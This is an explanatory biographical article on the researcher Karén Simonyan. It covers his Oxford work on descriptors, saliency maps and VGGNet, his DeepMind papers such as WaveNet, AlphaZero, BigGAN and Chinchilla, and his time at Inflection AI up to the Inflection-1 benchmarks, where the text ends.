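# Karén Simonyan: career and research, from Oxford to Microsoft AI

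## Oxford, VGGNet and Vision Factory, to 2014

Karén Simonyan is a deep learning researcher and, since March 2024, chief scientist of Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models. He was previously at the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind and Inflection AI, a start-up he co-founded in 2022. His best-known work is VGGNet, an image-recognition network he published from Oxford in 2014 with Andrew Zisserman, his former doctoral supervisor.

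### Neural networks and the ImageNet challenge

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It runs in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. In the networks of this period, that function usually turned negative numbers into zero. Each layer's results become the next layer's inputs. To train the network, researchers run labelled examples through it and measure the error of the output. They then use the chain rule of calculus, working from the last layer back to the first, to compute the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. This backward computation is called backpropagation. The training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more examples. VGGNet was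 trained for 370,000 such rounds.

A convolutional network is a type of neural network suited to images. Its weights are arranged in small grids called filters, which slide across the image and produce a high number wherever the patch underneath matches their pattern. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps. Because each filter is reused at every position in the image, the network needs far fewer weights than it would if every pixel had its own.

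Vision researchers compared such systems in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. For the classification task, entrants trained their systems on about 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories, then labelled 100,000 more whose correct labels the organisers withheld. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. The 2011 winner relied on largely hand-designed features. In 2012 a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, according to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Simonyan, then midway through his doctorate, was working mostly on methods like those the network had beaten.

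### The doctorate

Oxford's records list his thesis, *Large-scale learning of discriminative image representations*, as a DPhil (the university's name for a PhD) in Engineering Science, deposited on 29 November 2013. The title page gives Mansfield College, Trinity Term 2013, and two supervisors, Zisserman and Antonio Criminisi. In the acknowledgements, Simonyan (2013) thanked Andrea Vedaldi, "a long-term collaborator" in the Visual Geometry Group, Oxford's computer vision research group. He also thanked Microsoft Research, part of the company he joined eleven years later, for his PhD scholarship.

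The thesis is about descriptors, which turn an image or a patch of one into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same thing get similar lists. The standard descriptor for patches, SIFT, divides the patch into a four-by-four grid and sorts the edges in each cell into eight directions, giving 128 numbers. People had chosen that layout by hand. Simonyan treated the choice as an optimisation problem and learned the layout from data. He also made the problem convex, which means that a search cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Other chapters use learned descriptors to judge whether two photographs of faces show the same person, and describe a search engine that lets a clinician mark a region of an X-ray or brain scan and find the matching region in other patients' images.

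One chapter responds to the 2012 result. The Fisher vector, the strongest hand-designed method at the time, summarises in a single step how an image's local features depart from a typical distribution. Simonyan stacked several such steps to find out how much of the convolutional networks' advantage came from depth alone. The conference version, *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), describes the results as competitive with deep convolutional networks while requiring much less computation. Simonyan was a little franker in the thesis, reporting that stacking beat the single-step Fisher vector but that the convolutional network beat both. He also pointed out that his system trained in under a day on ordinary processors, without the specialised graphics-card code that the convolutional networks needed.

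He planned to explore this middle ground further but seems to have dropped the plan almost at once. By December 2013 he was publishing on convolutional networks proper, and in his 2014 papers he remained interested in depth but no longer used Fisher vectors.

### Saliency maps

The first of these papers asks what a trained network responds to in a picture. Zeiler and Fergus had put the motive plainly a few weeks before: without knowing how these models work, improving them comes down to trial and error. The answer that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave reuses the machinery of training. Write S(I) for the score that the network computes for one category, say "dog", when the input is the image I. S is a complicated function, but very close to any particular image I₀ a linear approximation holds:

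S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to I, taken at I₀.

The list w has one entry for every colour value of every pixel. A large entry means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the "dog" score a lot. Backpropagation already computes such derivatives for the weights, so the only new part is holding the weights fixed and carrying the calculation one step further back, to the pixels. The method then takes the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour entries and displays it as brightness. The resulting picture, called a saliency map, is generally brightest around the dog.

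The same paper also describes a technique that needs no photograph. It starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels, again by following gradients, to maximise the score for a chosen category, with a penalty to keep the pixel values from growing too large. The result is a kind of composite portrait of the category. The three researchers found that they had to maximise the raw score, because maximising the final probability gave poor pictures. They thought this was because the probability for "dog" also rises when the scores of all the other categories fall.

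The saliency map became an early tool of interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, probably because it takes one backward pass, works on an already trained network, and needs no labels beyond those used in training. Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the rival deconvolutional method of Zeiler and Fergus computes nearly the same quantity, except in how it handles the step that sets negative numbers to zero.

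To test the maps in practice, they entered them in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a system must draw a box around the object. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background, used a standard segmentation program to fill in the rest by colour, and drew a box around the result. The error was 46.4%. The winning system, trained on hand-drawn boxes, had an error of 29.9%, but 46.4% was still better than the 50.0% of the group's 2012 entry, which had also been trained on hand-drawn boxes.

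That is decent evidence that the maps land on objects, but weaker evidence that they show what the network relied on, which is what an auditor would want to know. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. An accurate map would highlight the water and do badly at localisation, while a map that merely traced the boat's outline would do well. The maps are also limited because a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. If a score rises with some feature up to a certain level and then stays flat, the derivative past that level is zero and the map is dark, even though removing the feature would lower the score sharply. Simonyan and colleagues warned that a map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, which is why they needed the segmentation program.

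### VGGNet

The network used to produce those maps had five convolutional layers and a top-5 error of 17.7%. Simonyan stayed at Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher, and over the next year the group reduced the error to about 7%.

In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) compared deep networks with older shallow methods and looked for techniques that both could use. Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, improved the shallow methods much as it did the deep ones, so at least part of the networks' lead had come from how they were trained. The British Machine Vision Association (2014) gave the paper its conference prize for Best Scientific Paper, which Simonyan shared with Ken Chatfield, Vedaldi and Zisserman.

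In the VGGNet paper, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the effect of depth by adding layers while keeping the general design fixed. A 224-by-224-pixel image passes through a stack of convolutional layers. At five points, a pooling step halves the height and width by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The number of channels starts at 64 and doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512. Three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, then turn the result into 1,000 category scores.

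Small filters made the extra depth feasible. Earlier winners had used large filters in their first layer, 11×11 or 7×7 pixels. VGGNet uses 3×3 filters throughout, the smallest size that still has a centre, a left and right, and an up and down. Stacking these filters lets them cover a larger area of the picture. Each output of a second 3×3 layer draws on a 3×3 block of first-layer outputs, and each of those draws on its own 3×3 block of pixels. The pixel blocks overlap and together reach one pixel further on every side, so each second-layer output covers 5×5 pixels, and each third-layer output covers 7×7.

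Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same area as one 7×7 layer but use fewer weights. A layer with C input channels and C output channels has a separate grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels, or C² grids in total. A 3×3 grid holds 9 weights, so three such layers have 3 × 9C² = 27C² weights. A single 7×7 layer has 49C², or 81% more. With 512 channels, that is about 7.1 million weights for the stack and 12.8 million for the single layer. The stack also applies the non-linear function three times instead of once, which lets it draw finer distinctions between categories.

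Simonyan and Zisserman tested this reasoning by replacing every pair of 3×3 layers in their 13-layer network with one 5×5 layer, which kept the coverage the same but reduced the depth. The error rate of the network's top prediction rose by 7%.

Their main results, on the 50,000 validation images, were these:

| Network | Layers with weights | Parameters (millions) | Top-5 error, trained at one image size | Top-5 error, trained at varied image sizes |
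|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 133 | 10.4% | – |
| B | 13 | 133 | 9.9% | – |
| C | 16, three of them 1×1 | 134 | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| D | 16 | 138 | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| E | 19 | 144 | 9.0% | 8.0% |

Error falls steadily from 11 layers to 16. Networks C and D have the same depth, but D does better, so the wider area covered by its 3×3 filters matters as well as the layer count. Going from 16 to 19 layers makes little difference. The 19-layer network is slightly worse in the fourth column and a tenth of a point better in the fifth. Simonyan and Zisserman acknowledged that the error levels off at 19 layers and suggested that even deeper models might help with larger datasets. Varying the size of the training images improved the 16-layer network far more than adding three layers did.

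The parameter column shows that eight more layers add only 11 million parameters. Most of the weights are in the first fully connected layer. After five halvings the image is 7 by 7 with 512 channels, and connecting all of those numbers to the layer's 4,096 outputs takes about 103 million weights, roughly three quarters of the 16-layer network's total.

A deep network that starts from badly chosen random weights may never begin to learn, so the pair trained the 11-layer version first and copied some of its layers into the deeper versions as a starting point. After submitting the paper, they found that a better way of choosing the random weights made this unnecessary. Each network took two to three weeks to train on a single machine with four graphics cards that NVIDIA had donated.

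### What the team won in 2014

Simonyan and Zisserman entered the 2014 ImageNet challenge under the team name "VGG". They came first in localisation and second in classification.

In localisation, each of the five guesses comes with a box, which counts only if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. For this task the pair changed the last layer of the 16-layer network to predict a box's position, width and height for every category instead of a score. Their error was 25.3%, lower than the 26.7% of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that another team had developed independently. GoogLeNet won the classification task with an error of 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for the Oxford entry, which averaged seven networks.

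In a later biography of Simonyan, one of its co-founders, Inflection AI wrote less precisely that he "designed VGGNet and won the prestigious ImageNet Challenge" at Oxford. He and Zisserman won the localisation task but not the classification task, for which they had originally built and measured the networks. A reader who knows the contest only by name would probably think they had won classification. The quoted sentence also leaves out Zisserman, the other author.

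Oxford lost narrowly. After the deadline, Simonyan and Zisserman reduced their error to 6.8% by averaging just two networks, and their best single network had an error of 7.0%, compared with 7.9% for a single GoogLeNet. These later results don't change the placing, but they suggest that GoogLeNet's win owed a good deal to averaging.

VGGNet was influential mainly because Simonyan and Zisserman released the trained 16- and 19-layer networks publicly. Other researchers could remove the final layer and use the remaining output as a ready-made image descriptor, which Simonyan's thesis had tried to learn by other means. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test with 20 kinds of object, a simple classifier using VGGNet's output scored 89.7% in average precision, compared with 82.4% for the prize-winning system of Chatfield and colleagues. The paper's final version lists other groups that had set new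 records in finding objects by swapping the 16-layer network into their own systems, and reports similar gains in image captioning and recognising materials. GoogLeNet needed less computation but had a more intricate layout.

### Video

A few months before the contest, Simonyan and Zisserman had tried convolutional networks on video, where the task is to name the action in a clip. Earlier attempts had given a network a stack of consecutive frames and relied on it to learn motion from them, with poor results. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) divided the task between two networks. One takes single frames. The other takes only optical flow, a computed record of how far each point moves horizontally and vertically between consecutive frames, stacked over ten steps. The system then combines the two networks' scores.

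On UCF-101, a collection of 13,000 clips showing 101 actions, the still-frame network was right 73.0% of the time, the motion network 83.7% and the combination 88.0%. The best earlier deep network had scored 65.4%. The system did worst on hammering. The frame network confused it with head massage (both tend to show faces), and the motion network confused it with tooth-brushing (both show a hand going up and down).

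The two-stream network had no clear advantage over hand-designed methods. The best of them scored 87.9% on UCF-101. On the smaller HMDB-51 collection, one that drew on Simonyan's own Deep Fisher Network reached 66.8%, compared with 59.4% for the two-stream network. Later researchers still adopted the two-stream design so widely that *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of the field, called it a major turning point in recognising human actions.

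### Vision Factory

Simonyan, Zisserman and Max Jaderberg, another researcher in Oxford's engineering department, also founded a company called Vision Factory. The University of Oxford described its aim as "unconstrained visual recognition of objects, actions, and text in real-world environments". The work on objects and actions matches the research above fairly closely. *Machine Learning Gets a Boost from Google* (2014), in the trade publication Datanami, described two products, one that picked out thousands of objects and actions in images and video and one that found text in them.

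Vision Factory was independent only briefly. On 23 October 2014 Google announced that the company's founders and the four founders of Dark Blue Labs, an Oxford start-up working on language, were joining DeepMind, the London AI laboratory Google had bought that January. Simonyan and Jaderberg moved fully to DeepMind, while Zisserman took a joint post and kept his chair at Oxford, according to the student newspaper Cherwell's *Oxford joins Google in Artificial Intelligence partnership*. Cherwell also credited Vision Factory with "one of the winning systems" at the 2014 ImageNet contest, but the VGGNet paper credits the university's Visual Geometry Group, supported by a European research grant.

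Datanami and Inflection AI both called the deal an acquisition, while Oxford's announcement described DeepMind as "teaming up" with the three founders. Google did not disclose the price. The "significant seven-figure contribution" that the University of Oxford announced was a separate gift from Google to two university departments. Google had also reportedly paid $400 million, according to Cherwell, or more than $500 million, according to Datanami, in its earlier purchase of DeepMind itself.

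The VGGNet paper was still in revision when its authors changed employers. The final version, for a 2015 conference, lists both at Oxford below the title, with a footnote giving Simonyan's new affiliation as Google DeepMind.

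## Research at DeepMind, 2014 to 2022

Simonyan stayed at DeepMind for more than seven years. He arrived as a specialist in image recognition and later worked on speech, board games, image generation and language models. Most of this was team research, and one paper has 80 authors, so his own contribution is often hard to identify.

The main source on his position is Inflection AI, the company he founded next. It described him as a principal scientist who "built and led the Large Scale Deep Learning team", which developed large models of real-world data. DeepMind also had a deep learning team with a shorter name. Koray Kavukcuoglu founded that team, according to Google's profile of him. Oriol Vinyals, another principal scientist, led it at the time of his MIT Technology Review speaker biography.

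Simonyan's publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Karen Simonyan*) fits the description of a research leader. After VGGNet he is never first author, the place that usually goes to whoever did most of the work. From 2017 to 2022 he is last author, usually the senior researcher's place, on eleven conference papers covering subjects from music to language models.

His first DeepMind papers were close to his Oxford work. He was second of four authors on the image-recognition paper *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015). The others were Jaderberg and Zisserman, with whom he had co-founded Vision Factory, and Kavukcuoglu. In 2017 he was third of twelve authors on the paper introducing Kinetics, a collection of human-action videos. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder with whom he later started Inflection AI, was also an author.

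### WaveNet

Simonyan's best-known work on sound is *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016), on which he was fourth of nine authors. Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, at least 16,000 per second. *WaveNet* describes a network trained to generate speech by producing that list one sample at a time. Speech systems at the time either joined snippets of recorded speech (the concatenative method) or generated settings for a separate program that turned them into sound (the parametric method).

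The probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its samples, each given all the samples before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network estimates each factor on the right. A sample normally has 65,536 possible values, which the team reduced to 256, spaced more closely for quiet sounds. To generate speech, the program picks a value according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the list and runs the network again for the next one. The network takes the text as a second input, in the form of features such as the current speech sound and whether its syllable is stressed.

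WaveNet is a convolutional network whose filters slide along the time axis. The filters are causal, meaning that each prediction depends only on past samples. Covering enough of the past is difficult with ordinary filters. If they are two samples long, each layer adds one sample of coverage, so ten layers cover 11 samples, less than a thousandth of a second.

Dilated filters solve this by skipping inputs. The first layer combines neighbouring samples, the second combines outputs two steps apart, the third four steps apart, and so on up to 512. Ten layers cover 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds. Each layer doubles the span covered, whereas each extra VGGNet layer at a given resolution widened it by a fixed amount. The team stacked several such blocks, and the text-to-speech version covered 240 milliseconds.

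Paid native speakers rated the naturalness of the speech from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), using sentences the network had not seen in training:

| Speech | US English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric system | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Recorded human speech | 4.55 | 4.21 |

WaveNet closed about half of the gap between the best earlier system and human speech in English, and about two thirds of it in Mandarin. The comparison was fair in that all the systems were trained on the same recordings, but the winning version of WaveNet also took its pitch from a separate model. With text features alone, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words, probably because its 240-millisecond window was too short to capture the intonation of a sentence.

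The network's design also made generation slow. During training, it could process all the samples of a recording at once because they were already known, but it had to generate new samples in order. A follow-up, *Parallel WaveNet* (2017), addressed this problem. Simonyan was the fourth of its 22 authors.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Simonyan also worked with David Silver's group on programs that taught themselves board games. He was third of 17 authors on the paper about AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go (*Nature*, 2017), and 12th of 13 on the one about AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the AlphaZero preprint, lists Silver, Thomas Hubert and Julian Schrittwieser as equal contributors.

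The strongest chess programs of the time searched millions of positions a second and scored them using criteria that human experts had written and tuned. AlphaZero starts with only the rules of the game. Its convolutional network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), where a win is +1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1.

The network guides a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program explores many possible sequences of moves from the current position. At each step, the program favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good estimates so far and that it has not tried often. When a sequence reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the averages for the moves leading there. The program then chooses its move according to how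 often it explored each option. These relative frequencies form a second set of move probabilities, π, which is generally better than the network's original set because it draws on looking ahead.

Training uses this difference. The program plays both sides of a game to the end and records the result z. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pushes the network's first guess towards the outcome of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the next searches, which provide better targets, so the program can improve from random play without human games.

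AlphaGo Zero already worked this way, but some of its features suited only Go. It assumed that every game ended in a win or a loss, and it used rotated and mirrored boards as extra training data, which chess doesn't allow because pawns move in one direction. Silver and colleagues removed both. They also updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one won 55% of their games.

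AlphaZero then played 100-game matches at one minute per move. It beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Against Elmo, the shogi champion program, it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight. In Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. It had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games during that time.

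The chess result shows that a general method could beat a program built on decades of specialised engineering, but the hardware was not matched, since AlphaZero ran on four AI chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero's advantage did not come from searching more positions, however, as it examined about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In Go, AlphaZero's opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days, far less than the final version.

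The algorithm is the same for all three games, but each game needed its own network, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. MuZero, the next system in the series, did not need to be given the rules. It planned with a model of the game that it had learned, and it also played Atari video games. Simonyan was fourth of twelve authors on the MuZero paper.

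### BigGAN

BigGAN, an image generator, is one of the clearest cases of Simonyan's own contribution. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) has three authors, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, and lists them as equal contributors.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. In the original form of the method, training looks for

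min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image and E means the average. The discriminator's training raises this quantity by telling the two kinds of image apart, and the generator's training lowers it by making them harder to tell apart.

Brock and colleagues scaled up the best existing system. They first increased the batch size, the number of images used for each weight update, and then the width, the number of channels in each layer. The table gives two standard quality scores, both computed with an image-recognition network. The Inception Score (IS) is higher when generated images fall clearly into recognisable categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real photographs.

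| Batch size | Width | Parameters (millions) | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (earlier system) | 64 | 81.5 | 52.5 | 18.65 |
| 512 | 64 | 81.5 | 58.8 | 15.30 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 81.5 | 76.9 | 12.39 |
| 2,048 | 96 | 173.5 | 93.0 | 9.54 |
| 2,048, with design changes | 96 | 158.3 | 99.3 | 8.51 |

Making the batch eight times larger raised the Inception Score by 46%, and the extra width added another 21%. The design changes, such as feeding the random numbers into several layers instead of only the first, made much less difference than size. Brock and colleagues suggested that a larger batch helps because it covers more of the variety in the data. Greater depth had worked for VGGNet, but doubling the depth didn't help here at first, though the team later found a deeper design that did.

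Their headline scores were better still, at 166.5 for IS and 7.4 for FID. The IS figure should be read with some caution, because they could also raise it after training by drawing the random numbers from a narrower range. This "truncation trick" makes individual images look better but the set less varied, and the IS does not penalise the loss of variety.

The larger models became unstable and eventually collapsed during training, so the team used copies saved just before the collapse. A strong enough penalty on the discriminator prevented the collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45%.

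### Gopher and Chinchilla

By 2021 Simonyan was working on large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. DeepMind's first very large one was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, listed Simonyan 35th of 80 authors and set out who did what. They credited him in three places:

- distillation and warm starting, which means training a model on another model's outputs, or starting it from another model's weights, as he had once done with VGGNet
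- sparse training, in which most of a model's weights stay at zero to save computation
- advising on the research, as one of nine advisers

Simonyan is not credited with the design of the model and its training, and he is not among the eleven people credited with the discussion section. In that section, Rae and colleagues called language models "a powerful tool for the development of safe artificial intelligence" and said this was a central motivation for the work. Simonyan's co-authorship is only weak evidence of his own views on safety.

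The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, followed in March 2022. It examined how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text. Jordan Hoffmann was the lead author and shared equal credit with Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre. Simonyan was listed 18th of 22 authors.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly

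C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token's prediction and four for the backward pass. For the two models this gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The formula is approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues calculated 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher, so they treated the two budgets as equal. Gopher had about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20.

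Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and was ahead in 51 subjects. On the BIG-bench tasks, it scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%.

To see why, consider how the team modelled the loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little training. Both shrink with diminishing returns as N and D grow. With C fixed, increasing N means reducing D, so the best choice balances the two terms. Gopher was far from that balance because it was large enough to make the second term small but was trained on too little text to do the same for the third. Chinchilla was smaller and trained on more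 text, which made the second term slightly larger but reduced the third by more.

The evidence came from more than 400 smaller models. In one experiment the team trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and found that models smaller or larger than the best size for a budget had higher loss. Using three methods, the team estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

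In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to training schedules. Weight updates normally shrink towards the end of training, and a model performs best if they finish shrinking when the data runs out. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for every model, so its results for shorter training came from runs whose updates had not yet finished shrinking. Those results looked worse than they would have if each short run had had a schedule of the right length.

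The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind had only two comparable runs at full scale, and Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which was more likely to include test material, so the team put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where it thought this was less of a problem. None of this seems enough to explain such a consistent lead.

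A smaller model also costs less to run, so developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

Simonyan was last author, a more senior position, on a related paper from February 2022, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022). The paper studied models that use only some of their parameters for each input. Adding parameters to such a model need not add computation, so the team derived scaling laws that treat parameter count and computation separately.

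### Flamingo

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, April 2022) brought together Simonyan's work on images and language. It joined an image-recognition network to Chinchilla, keeping both fixed and training new layers to connect them. The combined model could answer questions about pictures and videos when given a few examples in its prompt. With 32 examples, it beat the best specially trained systems on six of 16 tests, but it lagged behind the best specialised models at classifying images, the task VGGNet was built for. Simonyan was last of 27 authors, one of five marked as equal contributors, and shared the senior role with Jean-Baptiste Alayrac. Zisserman was also a co-author.

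### The Inflection biography

Inflection AI credited him with five papers in *Nature* and *Science* and a "key role" in AlphaZero, AlphaFold, WaveNet, BigGAN and Flamingo. The number of papers is right. Besides the three on games, they are a 2020 paper on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a 2021 paper on forecasting rain over the next few hours from radar images. dblp lists the four in *Nature* but not the *Science* version of the AlphaZero paper, which is cited in *ChessQA* (2025), a paper on how well language models understand chess.

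| Work | Journal and year | Simonyan's place |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | *Nature*, 2017 | 3rd of 17 |
| AlphaZero | *Science*, 2018 | 12th of 13 |
| AlphaFold (first system) | *Nature*, 2020 | 13th of 19 |
| MuZero | *Nature*, 2020 | 4th of 12 |
| Rainfall forecasting | *Nature*, 2021 | 15th of 20 |

Simonyan co-authored only the first AlphaFold paper. AlphaFold 2, the much more accurate successor published in *Nature* in 2021, is missing from his dblp list. That list has at least one gap, but the biography gives a total of five papers, and AlphaFold 2 would be a sixth. Readers could easily assume that "AlphaFold" in the biography means the more famous system.

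The biography's claim that he played a "key role" is well supported for BigGAN and Flamingo, which list him as an equal contributor, and plausible for WaveNet. It is harder to judge for AlphaZero and AlphaFold, where he appears far down the author list, because that position can mean anything from senior advice to a small contribution. The biography leaves out AlphaGo Zero, even though he is listed much higher on that paper than on AlphaZero.

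Inflection AI also credited him with more than 180,000 citations, without giving a date or source. TopSciNet's researcher-ranking page *Simonyan, Karen*, with data for 2025, lists 67,886 citations and an h-index of 40 (40 papers with at least 40 citations each). The two totals probably come from databases with different coverage, since some count preprints and many more conference papers than others. More than half of the TopSciNet citations (36,438) are to papers on which he was first author, all of which he wrote before joining DeepMind, according to dblp.

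## Inflection AI, 2022 to March 2024

Simonyan left DeepMind to found Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Suleyman announced the company on 8 March 2022, so the Chinchilla and Flamingo papers came out around the time of Simonyan's move. Suleyman became chief executive and Simonyan chief scientist. Hoffman joined the board but remained a partner at Greylock, the venture capital firm that helped set up the company. On Greylock's website, Suleyman described Inflection as an "AI-first consumer products company". He argued that people had always had to learn the language of machines, but that machines would now understand human language.

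The founders made Inflection a public benefit corporation, a US legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

Hoffman credited Suleyman and Simonyan with assembling the team. The first recruits that The Decoder (2022) named were Heinrich Küttler from Meta AI, Maarten Bosma and Rewon Child, both formerly of Google Brain, and Joe Fenton, a product manager at Google. Jordan Hoffmann, lead author of the Chinchilla paper, is the clearest case of a DeepMind colleague who followed Simonyan to Inflection. *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* (Jackson, 2024) listed him among the staff who later moved from Inflection to Microsoft.

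### Money and chips

Inflection raised $225 million in May 2022. On 29 June 2023, it announced another $1.3 billion, for a total of $1.525 billion (Inflection AI, 2023). Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia led the second round. That round valued the company at $4 billion, according to an unnamed source in the Bloomberg report *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024).

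Suleyman said in Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* that most of the money was for a computing cluster. It was to have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry standard for training AI. Inflection described it as the largest AI cluster in the world, while Fortune (2023) called it one of the most powerful. Nvidia, which made the chips, and Microsoft, which provided cloud computing, were also investors.

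The cluster had just over 3,500 H100s in mid-2023, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf*. That November the company was still looking forward to training on all 22,000, and it doesn't seem to have announced a model trained on that many before Simonyan left.

### Pi

Inflection released its one consumer product, a free chatbot called Pi (for "personal intelligence"), in May 2023. Pi was meant to be a companion, while most chatbots of the time were built to answer questions or carry out tasks. Hoffman, writing for Greylock, described it as a non-judgmental listener that could help with everyday problems or keep someone company.

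Inflection built Pi by training a large language model on a very large body of text, then adapting it using human preferences and a safety policy. The adaptation strengthened some of the model's abilities, suppressed others, and gave Pi the supportive manner that the company called EQ, or emotional intelligence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority pointed out in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that there was no objective way of measuring EQ, so it is hard to say how well this worked.

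By March 2024 Pi had a million daily and six million monthly users, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024). The average conversation lasted 33 minutes, and about 60% of each week's users returned the next week. The company's figures suggest a small but loyal audience.

### The three models

Inflection announced three language models while Simonyan was chief scientist. The company named no individual authors in its announcements and gave no details of the models' design or training data. The DeepMind papers have author lists, but the only evidence of what Simonyan contributed to these models is his job title. The comparisons below are with models from 2023 and early 2024, which later systems have far surpassed.

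Inflection AI released **Inflection-1** on 22 June 2023, having trained it on "thousands" of H100s. The company compared it mainly with models that had used no more training compute than Google's PaLM 540B, which used roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had not published the training compute for GPT-3.5, so Inflection guessed that GPT-3.5 belonged in this group. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, from the company's technical memo, *Inflection-1* (2023).

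| Test | Inflection-1 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 Large | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 57.1 | 80.7 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 35.4 | 48.1 | – | 67.0 |

Inflection-1 beat Chinchilla by about five points on MMLU. It did worse than GPT-3.5 only on code, and the company explained that its products did not need advanced programming.

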